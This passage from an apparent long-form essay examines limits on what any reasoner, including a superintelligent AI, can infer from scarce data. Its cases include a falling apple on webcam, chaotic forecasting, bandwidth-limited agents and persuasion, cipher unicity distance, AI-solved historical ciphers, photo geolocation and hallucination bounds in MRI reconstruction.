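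A single falling apple also reveals almost nothing about how gravity changes with distance. According to Newton, the pull grows as the apple gets closer to the centre of the Earth, which carries it about 50 nanometres farther in a one-metre fall than a constant acceleration would. Air resistance holds it back by about three millimetres, more than 50,000 times as much. Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over the same fall.

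The differences are larger in the sky, but a webcam would miss those too. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post gives 38), and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. In a webcam with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 170 arcseconds. A century of Mercury's extra motion would span a quarter of a pixel, and the bending about a hundredth.

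### Thinking of a theory, ranking it and confirming it

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would consider Newton's theory highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal sets aside a weaker reading, in which the AI only lists the equations among many others, because random typing could produce them too.

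Thinking of general relativity requires no video. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and Solomonoff induction starts with every computable theory before the first frame arrives. If Yudkowsky's claim is only that a superintelligence could think of the theory, he is right, but the claim has few practical consequences. An AI with a trillion theories and no way to choose between them can't use any of them to predict or build anything.

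Ranking general relativity highly is harder. In *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), Yudkowsky sketches how an AI might do it. The AI notices that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It then objects that Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space, looks for theories in which influences travel locally, arrives at a universal speed limit, and concludes that general relativity "might be worth testing". The weak step is from a falling apple to Newton's laws. The video shows a constant acceleration but no attracting body, so the AI has no action at a distance to object to.

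One of titotal's rival explanations helps the other side, though. A viewer can't tell whether the apple is falling to the ground or the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the same idea in 1907, that acceleration mimics gravity, as Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump*. An AI that noticed the ambiguity would have one of the main ideas behind general relativity. It would still need a reason to believe that light has the same speed for every observer, and three frames of an apple don't provide one.

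Some readers defended the claim by arguing that a mind fluent in curved geometry might find Einstein's theory about as simple as Newton's. It would then give the two theories similar prior probabilities. But the frames would not favor either theory, so any preference between them would come entirely from the prior. A rule that things near the ground accelerate downwards at a constant rate is shorter than either theory and predicts the same pixels.

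Others suggested that the AI could start by studying light, since colour fringes and the spectrum of sunlight contain clues to modern physics. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, so, like the human eye, it can't distinguish some lights that have different spectra.

Einstein's success is the best evidence that a reasoner can get far with little data. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein studied the other laws of physics, learned what such laws tend to look like, and inferred the likely form of a law of gravity, rather than working backwards from the motions of planets. A reasoner who ignored that wider evidence would have needed far more observations of gravity itself.

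This argument explains why a good prior is so powerful, but Einstein's prior drew on a lot of evidence. Zahavy describes what physicists already knew. James Clerk Maxwell's equations covered electricity, magnetism and light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Loránd Eötvös had found that the mass that resists a push and the mass on which gravity acts are equal to about one part in a billion. A webcam viewer with no other knowledge would have none of these results.

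Einstein also made mistakes, but Yudkowsky writes that correcting them required no further experimental evidence. In Zahavy's account, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913, rejected them because of an error, and published a different theory. Einstein abandoned that theory in 1915, partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. The observations of the orbit weren't new, but they helped rule out a wrong theory as well as support the right one.

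Confirming general relativity requires measurements for which its predictions differ from those of rival theories by more than the noise. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his equations gave the right motion for Mercury, and astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. Webcam footage of an apple doesn't contain a difference that large, so no analysis can find one, and titotal's objection to this claim applies to every possible reasoner.

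### Forecasting a chaotic system

Prediction faces a further limit even when the laws are known. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on *chaos*, the exponential growth of small uncertainties over time. If an error doubles in a time τ, starts at size δ and becomes intolerable at size D, a forecast is useful for a time

T = τ log₂(D/δ)

As with the heated rod, the returns on better data are logarithmic. Halving the initial error lengthens the forecast by only one doubling time, a thousandfold reduction adds about ten, and a millionfold reduction adds about 20.

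Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than guessing from historical records for the same place. Better instruments and larger computers can extend this limit, but not indefinitely, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty in the positions and speeds of atoms, and chaos can enlarge it until it affects things people can see.

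A superintelligence could still predict some features of a chaotic system, because the system's average behaviour is often stable. Someone who can't forecast rain for a particular day next year can still estimate how much rain will fall that month. In more complicated systems, the averages also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They found evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but they leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

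Critics of this argument point out that intelligent agents can act as well as forecast, and can often steer a system that they can't predict. Small errors in the tilt of a one-metre stick standing on end double about every 0.18 seconds. This is exponential growth like that in a chaotic system, although the stick isn't chaotic. Measuring the starting tilt a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast of its fall by only 1.8 seconds. Yet many people can balance such a stick on one hand for minutes, because they keep watching it and correcting its movement. A planner can also choose actions that work whatever happens, such as taking an umbrella.

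Steering still requires information from a sensor. Control theorists have proved that stabilising a system of this kind takes at least one bit per doubling time for each direction in which it is unstable. For a stick that can fall only to the left or right, that is about 5.5 bits per second. No controller can balance it using a sensor that delivers 1.4 bits per second, like the slow one described earlier. The reply is therefore strongest for an agent that can keep observing and acting, since an agent that loses contact with the system has only its forecast.

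### Interface-bound agents

*Interface bound agents #3*, a 2026 post by the blogger billjackson7, extended the argument from forecasting to everything an agent does. An agent receives information through its sensors and affects the world through actuators, such as motors. Shannon's capacity limits how many bits per second the sensors can deliver, and by the data processing inequality, no amount of thought can add information about the world to what they deliver. The actuators limit the agent's output in the same way. If an agent can send only a 0 or a 1 each second, it can control its surroundings at no more than one bit per second.

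One example in the post is an AI that receives sound as a series of samples. At one sample per second, it can follow signals up to half a hertz, which is enough for slow Morse code but not for speech. At 8,000 samples per second, it can understand speech. These limits assume that a filter removes higher frequencies before sampling. At one sample per second without a filter, a tone of 1,000.2 hertz produces exactly the same samples as a tone of 0.2 hertz. A listener who already knows that the tone lies between 1,000 and 1,000.5 hertz can work out its frequency from those samples.

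Another example is a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid. Specifying each position takes 6 bits, so the whole arrangement takes 60, and a controller that sends one bit per second needs at least a minute. billjackson7 concludes that if vibration shifts the objects within about ten seconds, no controller sending at that rate can complete the task, however intelligent it is.

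The conclusion is reasonable for these numbers. If each object slips to one of the four neighbouring squares every ten seconds, the ten objects create two bits of new uncertainty per second, twice what the controller can send. But the count of 60 bits assumes that every arrangement of ten different objects is a possible target. If the objects are identical, about 37 bits are enough. If the robot arm already holds a program for the required arrangement, a single bit can start it, just as one bit can launch a rocket if other people have built it and are waiting for the signal. The number of bits an agent sends limits how finely it can choose between outcomes, but is a poor measure of how large those outcomes are.

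billjackson7 then applies the idea to superpersuasion, the ability to talk people reliably into specific actions. A conversation carries a few hundred bits per second in each direction, while a person's state of mind changes over minutes, hours or days as other things happen and other people speak up. The post suggests that this makes an almost hypnotic kind of persuasion unlikely.

Limited capacity does not support that step. Suppose a fixed script, which uses no information about the listener, persuades one person in a million. By the bound that Majumdar and colleagues proved for robots, raising the success rate to near certainty requires at least about 20 bits about the listener. At 200 bits per second, a conversation could deliver them in a tenth of a second. The bound is only a minimum, so persuasion may still be impossible for other reasons. People may respond in ways the conversation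 does not reveal, or change their minds after talking to a friend. Finding out whether such reasons rule out persuasion would require evidence about people.

The same bound is much stricter when blind guessing almost never works. An agent trying to identify a random 128-bit key needs at least 63 bits of information about the key to succeed half the time. If its sensor delivers one bit per second, the agent must wait at least a minute, and longer if most of those bits concern something else.

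### A test with the science of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that resembles Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis would use this "Einstein Test" to assess artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across a broad range of thinking. To pass, a system that knows only the science of 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

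Such a system would start with far more relevant data than three frames of an apple. The science of 1911 included Maxwell's equations, special relativity, Riemann's geometry, and the measurements of Michelson, Morley and Eötvös. Astronomers had also established the anomaly in Mercury's orbit from long series of telescope observations. These results came from experiments that isolated one variable at a time, which titotal says scientific deduction requires. The record also included Einstein's 1907 insight about acceleration and gravity, and his 1911 prediction that the Sun would bend starlight, though by only about half the correct amount.

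A system that passed would show that better reasoning can produce a new theory from an existing record with little or no further data, perhaps much faster than the eight years Einstein took. That would support Yudkowsky's view that human scientists use evidence inefficiently. It would be weaker evidence that an AI can invent a theory's basic assumptions, because one of Einstein's most important assumptions was already in print in 1911. Zahavy argues that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, but that such models lack the means to come up with those assumptions.

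## Tests of how much can be read from little data

Yudkowsky's story led to a practical test in 2022, the "Alien Message" contest. The organiser posted one unlabelled file on an online forum, with a cover story about a friend at NASA who wanted to know what it meant. Readers had two weeks to work out the process that had generated the file, ideally by writing a short program that reproduced it. They were allowed to work together and found a full solution in two days.

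### How readers decoded the file

The file was 16,760 bytes long. Readers noticed that every eighth byte was nearly always 63, 64, 191 or 192, so the data probably came in blocks of eight bytes. Double precision, a common format for storing numbers with fractional parts, uses eight bytes per number. One of those bytes holds the number's sign and a rough indication of its size, which explains why so few values appeared there. Reading the file as double-precision numbers gave 2,095 values between about −4 and 4.2.

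The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The fourth number, 0.65, is half the first, and the fifth, 1.05, is half the second. The seventh and eighth, −1.15 and 1.15, differ only in sign, and such pairs recur later in the file. One reader plotted the ratios between all pairs of numbers and saw diagonal lines, a sign that some process kept drawing on earlier values.

Another participant used these clues to find the rule. The program works through the list from the front while appending numbers to the end. It looks at the next two numbers, p and q. If either has an absolute value greater than 2, it appends p/2 and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends pq + 1, p − q and q − p, and moves forward two places. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. A program of fewer than 20 lines reproduced the file exactly, whereas an ordinary compression program had only reduced it to 59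 per cent of its original size.

The organiser counted the result in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy, because double precision is a human standard that many programmers recognise and because the file contained everything the process had produced, rather than a few measurements of something larger. A sceptic from the discussion that had inspired the contest was disappointed by the familiar format, having explicitly excluded trivial encodings when arguing that unknown files are hard to decode. However, the organiser suspected that the cover story had made the puzzle harder, because many readers dismissed the right format as one that aliens would not use.

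The lack of noise also helped. The file gives each number to about 16 digits, so if the product of two numbers plus one equals a later number, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. With only two decimal places, there would be about 800 possible values for about 2.2 million pairs of numbers, so thousands of pairs would match any given number by chance. Someone could still have found the rule by looking for a pattern in the positions of the matches, but it would have taken much longer.

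### A harder file and a message with pictures

A harder puzzle, titled *Challenge*, soon followed. The program behind its file was about as long as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The puzzle's author expected nobody to solve it, and no solution had appeared beneath it by May 2024. AI models began solving old ciphers in large numbers more than two years later, so the puzzle would make a good test for current models. Anyone could check an answer by running it.

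The organiser of the first contest pointed out that it is easy to make such a puzzle nearly impossible to solve by using a cryptographic random number generator. The obstacle would then be computation, as with an ordinary cipher.

One reader of *Challenge* said a realistic alien message would arrive as a noisy recording with gaps, and the recipient would have to work out how fast the symbols came before correcting any errors. However, senders who wanted to be understood would probably include some recognisable regularity in every layer of the message.

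The German astrophysicist René Heller followed that principle in the SETI Decrypt Challenge, which ran from 26 April to 3 June 2016. Heller published an invented message of 1,902,341 binary digits, supposedly from a civilisation 50 light years away. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggests seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The digits form pictures and numbers when arranged this way. Heller asked six questions about the senders, and 66 individuals or teams answered correctly. They worked out, for example, that the senders were typically 2.45 metres tall and lived for 180 years. The message gave the lifetime as a multiple of the signal's 50-year travel time.

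About 30 others sent answers that were not fully correct. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, so the success rate can't be calculated from the 66 successes. Heller also admitted not knowing the answer to one question, which asked what kind of object the senders lived on. A picture showed four bodies, but it was consistent with the senders living on either the fourth planet of a dim star or a moon of a giant planet.

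### Unicity distance

For ciphers, Shannon found a way to estimate how much text is enough to determine the answer. The *unicity distance* is

U = H(K)/D

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. English letters are much more predictable and carry only about 1.5 bits each, so D is about 3.2 bits.

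A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one. There are 26! possible keys, so the key's entropy is log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. Dividing by the redundancy of English, about 3.2 bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters, which is roughly how much ciphertext is needed to determine the message uniquely.

This is because wrong keys mostly produce gibberish. In Shannon's idealised model, a wrong key turns a text of N letters into random letters, which look like English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N). With 2⁸⁸ keys to try, the expected number of false solutions is about 2^(88 − 3.2N). It falls below one at 28 letters and is about one in a trillion at 40. In a much shorter text, such as a single word of five different letters, the answer could be HOUSE, NIGHT or any other five-letter word without a repeated letter.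 A better codebreaker would find more of these words but could not choose between them without knowing something else about the message.

Codebreakers can find the right key for longer texts because simple substitution leaves the patterns of the language intact, as Scientific American explains. E makes up more than 12 per cent of the letters in English text and Z less than 0.1 per cent, so the most common symbol on a page probably stands for E.

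The formula also explains why some long keys give little protection. A *running key* cipher combines the message with a passage from a book, letter by letter. The key is as long as the message, but it is in English, so its entropy grows by only about 1.5 bits per letter while the redundancy grows by 3.2. A sufficiently long message can therefore be solved in principle. The key of a one-time pad is random, so its entropy grows by 4.7 bits per letter and always exceeds the redundancy. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who writes the codebreaking blog Cryptiana (2026), was not convinced that anyone could solve a running key cipher in practice and posted a challenge on 1 February 2026. By 7 February Matthew Brown had recovered far more than the 20 consecutive words Tomokiyo had asked for. Brown used a computer to try long dictionary words and extended the resulting fragments by hand.

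An ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of at most about 40 letters, so only the time needed to search through the keys protects longer texts.

### Two spy messages near the limit

The German codebreaking writer Klaus Schmeh tested how short a ciphertext codebreakers could solve by posting a series of texts in the Playfair cipher, which encrypts letters in pairs using a five-by-five grid. By one estimate, the cipher's unicity distance in English, the length at which a ciphertext should have only one plausible solution, is 22.69 letters. George Lasry solved a 50-letter text on the day Schmeh posted it, and by the end of 2019 other codebreakers had solved texts of 30, 28 and 26 letters. The next two, of 24 and 22 letters, went unsolved for years.

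Bean and Helm (2025) report in *New records for Playfair solutions* that they eventually solved the 24-letter and 22-letter messages by searching for keys that gave English-looking text, using up to 96 parallel threads. They scored about 4 billion candidate readings of the longer message and 1.8 billion of the shorter one. Most were ungrammatical, but many were grammatical. For the shorter message, both of their main language models ranked WOULD EVERYONE CARE FOR IT first.

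Bean and Helm then sent Schmeh files with the million best candidates for each message. Schmeh replied that one model had ranked the right answer in the top 2,000 for the longer message and the top 5,000 for the shorter one, and that both answers might be relevant to a spy. After a long review by hand, Bean and Helm settled on FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT.

Schmeh's reply provided new information. Narrowing a million candidates to 2,000 takes about 9 bits of information, and narrowing them to 5,000 takes about 8. Bean and Helm accept that in practice they could not have identified the intended solutions from the scores alone, even though the longer message exceeds the estimated unicity distance. They attribute this to the missing words, since the full sentence "Find the dead drops below the bridge" would have scored very highly. The estimate assumes ordinary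 English, which is more predictable than telegraphic English.

Results changed abruptly between 26 and 24 letters. Both of the main word-based models ranked the correct answer to the 26-letter text, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, first. For the shorter texts, the letter-based models never ranked the right answer in the top 50,000 of the million best candidates for each text. Bean and Helm suggest that a model trained only on military or spy texts might have done well. Such a model would have a better prior, but it would help only with messages that really came from spies.

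### Old ciphers that AI solved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. According to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, Tomokiyo found that AI had since mid-September solved most of the ciphers on Cryptiana's list of unsolved ciphers.

The best-known case is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which gives the positions of French and allied troops in about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve it in six hours, and Tomokiyo checked the result. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Church gave the model a single low-resolution scan of a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the symbols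 and broke the cipher. Redundancy probably helped with the blur as well as the cipher, because a misread symbol in a text of that length produces a misspelt word that the reader can correct.

The letter had gone undeciphered for more than 200 years partly because few people had tried to read it. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, and that AI mostly contributes persistence. The length of time a cipher has gone unsolved is therefore poor evidence that it contains too little information to be solved.

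Another solution came from the testing company Vals AI. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model took 44 minutes to decipher two lines of 32 numbers each by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. The model used the 32 numbered paragraphs that come before the cipher, whereas earlier codebreakers had looked for an alphabet that would turn numbers into letters. The first number in each line identifies a word in the first paragraph, the second number identifies a word in the second paragraph, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

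Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, takes the result as evidence that AI is good at problems involving a lot of searching and testing. Some of Schneier's readers doubted the solution, and one asked whether the cipher appears in the original 1653 edition, since Jaff cites an 1834 reprint. Its absence would affect who wrote the prayer but not what the numbers mean. The redundancy of 64 English letters is about 205 bits, so a wrong rule has practically no chance of producing two readable lines. The solution needs only one small adjustment, counting a two-word Latin phrase as one word.

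The model then solved most of a longer cipher by Urquhart, with 285 numbers that refer to successive pages of a book. This solution fits the rule more loosely. Of the 275 positions the model could read, 231 fit exactly and 44 are off by one to three words. The solution is very unlikely to be an accident, even though enough shifts of this kind could turn random letters into a message. Specifying which positions to shift, and by how far, takes fewer than 300 bits, while 275 letters of English have about 880 bits of redundancy. Nine letters in the fifth line still make no sense.

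### Help from other documents

Several of the solutions depended on more than the encrypted text. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes five messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent in February 1944. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old Turkish security researcher, found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of the five. Bozbulut and several AI models compared the two and worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book, which made it possible to read all five messages.

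In another case, GPT-6 Astra broke an Enigma-encrypted German army message of 10 July 1941. Breen (2026) argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that the key step was noticing what other information was available. The model appears to have found a note about related messages in the German federal archives. It also cited files that are not on the website of Frode Weierud, the researcher who published the note, and he could not tell how it had obtained them.

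Finding the right document in an archive takes skill, but the document adds new data. These successes therefore provide little evidence of what a model could do with the encrypted text alone. The Urquhart solutions are closer to such a test because the key was in the same books as the ciphers, although the model still needed those books.

An encrypted paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, may have been too short to solve by analysis, according to Cryptiana. Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher only after finding a letter from 1578 in which someone had written the decipherment in the margin.

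### Why some ciphers remain unsolved

Tomokiyo told AFP that some tough problems could remain unsolved for years because AI has less data relevant to them. The lengths of the remaining ciphers suggest that a shortage of data is the obstacle for only some of them.

The clearest example of a text that is too short is a 13-symbol cipher from the Zodiac Killer, who murdered several people in California in the late 1960s. The cipher follows the words "My name is". According to *zodiac z13*, no solution is generally accepted, although one codebreaker recently claimed to have solved it. If it is a simple substitution cipher in English, its 13 letters provide about 42 bits of redundancy, less than half of the 88 needed to determine the key. Many names fit the pattern of symbols, so only evidence from outside the cipher could confirm one of them.

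The Dorabella cryptogram, which the composer Edward Elgar sent to a friend in 1897, has 87 characters, about three times the unicity distance for simple substitution. If it were English in that cipher, codebreakers should have solved it long ago. Foxon, in *Artificial neural network for hoax cryptogram identification*, trained a network on 10,000 passages of English and 10,000 strings of random letters to test whether the cryptogram might be nonsense. The network gave it a probability of 0.9996 of being English. But the network could only choose between English and random letters, and as Foxon notes, Elgar may have used another kind of cipher, encrypted shorthand, or written gibberish that resembles real text.

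The main difficulty with the Dorabella cryptogram may be that nobody knows the forward model, which here is the type of cipher. This uncertainty adds to the entropy of the key, and so to the length of text needed for a unique solution. But a million equally likely types with keys of similar size would add only about 20 bits, or six or seven letters. The cryptogram may therefore be long enough to solve in principle, if it contains a message.

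Another Zodiac cipher, with 340 characters, went unsolved for 51 years, and some suspected it was meaningless before a team solved it in 2020. An AI's failure to find a message in a text therefore does not prove that there is none. Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about a supposedly coded book by the Elizabethan scholar John Dee, and the model concluded that the book consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. That is plausible, since Dee's assistant claimed to be receiving the text from angels, but the model could have missed a message.

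Some ciphers are designed to have two solutions. Cryptiana describes one by the sixteenth-century French diplomat Blaise de Vigenère that combines two messages in the same encrypted text. A writer could reveal one message and keep the other secret.

The successes do not show how often AI succeeds. Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers and steered it away from the hardest ones. In the previous months, Jaff had tried other leading models and got no verified solutions. News reports rarely cover failures like these. A better test gives a model a whole collection of texts chosen in advance, as *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* does with a set of encrypted postcards. It also tests transcription separately from decipherment, so that misreading the handwriting does not count as failing to break the cipher.

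### Where a photograph was taken

Ordinary photographs contain much that most people overlook. Road markings, plants, soil and the design of electricity poles differ from country to country, and players of the online game GeoGuessr use them to work out where a street scene was photographed. In 2023 Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford University presented PIGEON, a model trained for this game. Given four pictures covering the view in every direction, it named the right country 92 per cent of the time and placed 40 per cent of scenes within 25 kilometres of their true location.

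General-purpose models can also work out where a photograph was taken. In 2025 Weidi Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 50 photographs of people in everyday settings, and it located 60 per cent of the photographs to within a mile. Street layouts and front-yard designs were among the most useful clues, and hiding such details made the model less accurate.

These impressive results require surprisingly little information. A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers about one part in 76,000 of the Earth's land, so picking the right one takes about 16 bits. A circle with a radius of one mile takes about 24. A photograph of several million pixels can easily hold that much, provided its details vary from place to place in ways the model has learned from the many labelled pictures in its training data. A person who had never seen a picture of another country could study the same photograph for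 years without working out where it was taken.

Street scenes also suit the task well because they are sharp and well lit, and usually include signs, buildings or plants. A close-up of a plain white wall might match millions of places, and a viewer could not identify the right one, however much they knew.

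## Experiments with AI image reconstruction

Image reconstruction programs fill in parts of a picture that the sensor did not record. Hospitals already use neural networks for this in their scanners. Researchers often have a complete image to compare with the result, so they can measure how much the networks improve the picture and what they get wrong.

### A neural network as a prior

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strength of wave patterns of different fineness and direction in a slice of the body. It takes these measurements one line at a time, and a computer adds the patterns together to form a picture. Each line takes time, so skipping some shortens the scan. With a single receiver coil, the skipped patterns are in the null space, because changing them would not change the reading.

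To train a network to fill in these patterns, developers remove some of the lines from complete scans, have the network produce a picture from the rest, and compare it with the picture from the complete scan. A training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference, over thousands of scans. If the program minimises the squared error, the ideal network returns the average of all the images that could have produced the reading, each weighted by its probability. The trained network thus contains a prior. It is far more detailed than the one in Tikhonov regularization, which assumes only that small answers are more likely than large ones.

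In 2020 researchers at Duke University applied the same approach to photographs with PULSE, a program that enlarged a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. It searched the realistic faces that a neural network could generate for one that matched the input when shrunk. Each input pixel became 4,096 output pixels, so nearly all the detail came from the network. When users gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned a realistic image of a white man that matched the pixels when shrunk.

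### What networks gain in MRI

In *Is a 3-Minute Knee MRI Protocol Sufficient for Daily Clinical Practice?* (2025), researchers combined a neural network with compressed sensing to cut the time for knee scans of 20 healthy volunteers from 11 minutes to about 3 minutes 36 seconds. Readers judged whether structures were abnormal with an accuracy of 0.875 on the fast images and 0.846 on the standard ones. However, sensitivity was better on the standard images, meaning that readers missed fewer real abnormalities. A method that smooths away small irregularities would produce this pattern, though healthy volunteers probably have too few abnormalities to establish that this happened.

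In a larger comparison, reported by the trade news site AuntMinnie, Altmann and colleagues examined 211 patients with suspected strokes. The standard examination took 14 minutes 18 seconds, and the accelerated one took 3 minutes 4 seconds for the same set of sequences.

Hospitals can also use the gain to get finer images. These normally take longer to scan, because smaller voxels (three-dimensional pixels) give weaker signals. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026), pixel width in most sequences fell from 0.4 to 0.2 millimetres and slices became thinner, which cut the volume of each voxel to about a fifth. The whole examination still became slightly shorter. *Enhancing resolution and image quality in musculoskeletal MRI using deep learning reconstruction* (2026) reports finer images of the hip and ankle in scans that were 22 and 24 per cent shorter, but the shoulder scan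 was only 4 per cent shorter.

Lyo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, compared 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, covering the brain, spine and other regions. Four neuroradiologists rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which method produced each image. Overall quality averaged 3.56, slightly above neutral, but the readers agreed poorly with one another. Lyo and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a sign that the two kinds of image are functionally equivalent. This interpretation is generous, because the disagreement could also mean the ratings were too unreliable to reveal a difference.

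A reader can't tell from a sharp image whether a particular detail was in the patient. Small changes can also affect computer measurements of the images. Haller and Hedderich (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, warn that slight changes in contrast could bias estimates of brain volume when researchers compare new scans with older ones. They add that nobody has settled how much acceleration is clinically useful.

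### Feasible sets and kernel size

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out how far a reconstruction can be wrong while still looking right. They start with a set of realistic images, such as all plausible brain scans, and assume that the noise is always smaller than some size ε. The *feasible set* of a reading y is then the set of all realistic images x that fit it:

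‖y − F(x)‖ < ε

The diameter D of a reading's feasible set is the distance between the two most different images in the set. The *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter across all possible readings. A prior that rules out more images makes the feasible sets smaller, so the kernel size depends on the class of objects as well as on the sensor.

The last step of the counting argument for the Calderón problem also applies here. If two images x and x′ in the same feasible set are a distance D apart, either could be the true one, and any answer is at least D/2 away from one of them. So no method can guarantee an error below D/2, even if it chooses its answer at random.

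A method can achieve this limit for two images by returning the image halfway between them, but that image is usually a blurred overlay that no one would take for a real scan. A method that must return a realistic image may have to choose x or x′ and risk an error of D. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method never errs by more than the kernel size if its outputs are always realistic and fit their readings.

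They also describe a way to estimate D from a collection of images. A program applies the forward model to every image, keeps those that fit the reading and measures the distance between the two that differ most. Adding images cannot lower the estimate, so half of it is a valid lower limit for every method even when the collection is small. This assumes that every image in the collection is realistic and that the noise level is right.

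### A 4 that comes back as a 9

The clearest of their experiments uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Iagaru and colleagues blurred the images and shrank them to 12 by 12, which reduced 784 numbers to 144. The null space of this sensor therefore has at least 640 dimensions. They then trained the same type of network three times to restore the originals, once without noise and twice with noise added to the small images, at total sizes of 0.3 and 0.6. They removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images to imitate a training set that doesn't cover everything the network will be given.

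Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it was not trained on. The sensor discards most of the numbers, but no two digits in the collection have the same small version. The kernel size for this collection is therefore zero, and a good network could in principle find the right digit. Some of the differences it must use are too slight for a person to see.

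However, noise of size 0.3 can make two readings coincide if they are up to 0.6 apart, and the nearest small images differ by only 0.2 to 0.4. The network trained with this much noise hallucinated on some test images. With noise of size 0.6, the hallucinations were more frequent and more severe, as judged by eye.

In one example, the network turned a 4 into a 9. The two digits often differ only in whether the top is open or closed, and blurring nearly erases the gap. When Iagaru and colleagues blurred and shrank the false 9, the result matched the reading to within the noise, so checking the picture against the reading would not reveal the mistake.

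Repeating the reconstruction would not reveal the error either. Iagaru and colleagues added 50 different samples of noise to the small version of the false 9 and ran the network on each. The results still looked like a 9. In the region where the two digits differ, every result was at least 0.90 per pixel away from the true 4 and at most 0.70 away from the original false 9. For another test image, which the network turned into an 8, the results stayed even closer to the false digit, at most 0.36 away from it and at least 0.85 from the true one.

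Leaving 4s out of the training images caused errors only where noise made both digits possible. The network trained without noise had not seen any 4s either, and it drew them correctly. Adding 4s to the training set would probably help with readings that fit a 4 better than a 9. But for a reading that fits both equally well, a network that learned to answer "4" would start getting the 9s wrong.

### When a false detail transfers

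Iagaru and colleagues turn this last point into a theorem. Let x be the true image and d a detail that is not in it, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 4. With noise e, the sensor's reading can be written in two ways:

F(x) + e = F(x + d) + e′

where e′ = e − (F(x + d) − F(x)). If e′ is also small enough to count as noise, the reading could equally have come from the image with the detail. A method that is accurate on that image will return it, and will do the same when the detail is absent.

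The theorem covers methods whose outputs are realistic and fit their readings. For a false detail d and a range of noise, it sets an error threshold of at most half the detail's size. The method adds d to x throughout that range if and only if its error on x + d is always below the threshold for the matching noise e′, and it reproduces x + d exactly at least once. In other words, the method adds false 9s because it reconstructs real 9s accurately.

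Both e and e′ must be smaller than ε, so F(x) and F(x + d) can differ by at most 2ε. A method that always fits its readings can therefore add false details only if they would have barely changed those readings. It can't add, for example, a large bright object that the sensor would have clearly recorded.

Hallucination is unavoidable for some details below this limit. Suppose a method returns a single realistic image that fits the reading, and the feasible set has diameter D. Some image in that set is at least D/2 away from the one returned. If that image is the true one, the output contains a realistic error of at least D/2. The details that Iagaru and colleagues call small are small only in comparison with D. In the digit test, they were large enough to change one numeral into another.

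They prove the same for any method that produces realistic outputs but is too stable, meaning its output hardly changes as the noise varies. Developers often add noise to the training data to make a network more stable, but this alone does not protect against hallucination. Shrinking the feasible sets does protect against it, but requires a better sensor, less noise or a narrower class of realistic images.

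### Accuracy at the cost of stability

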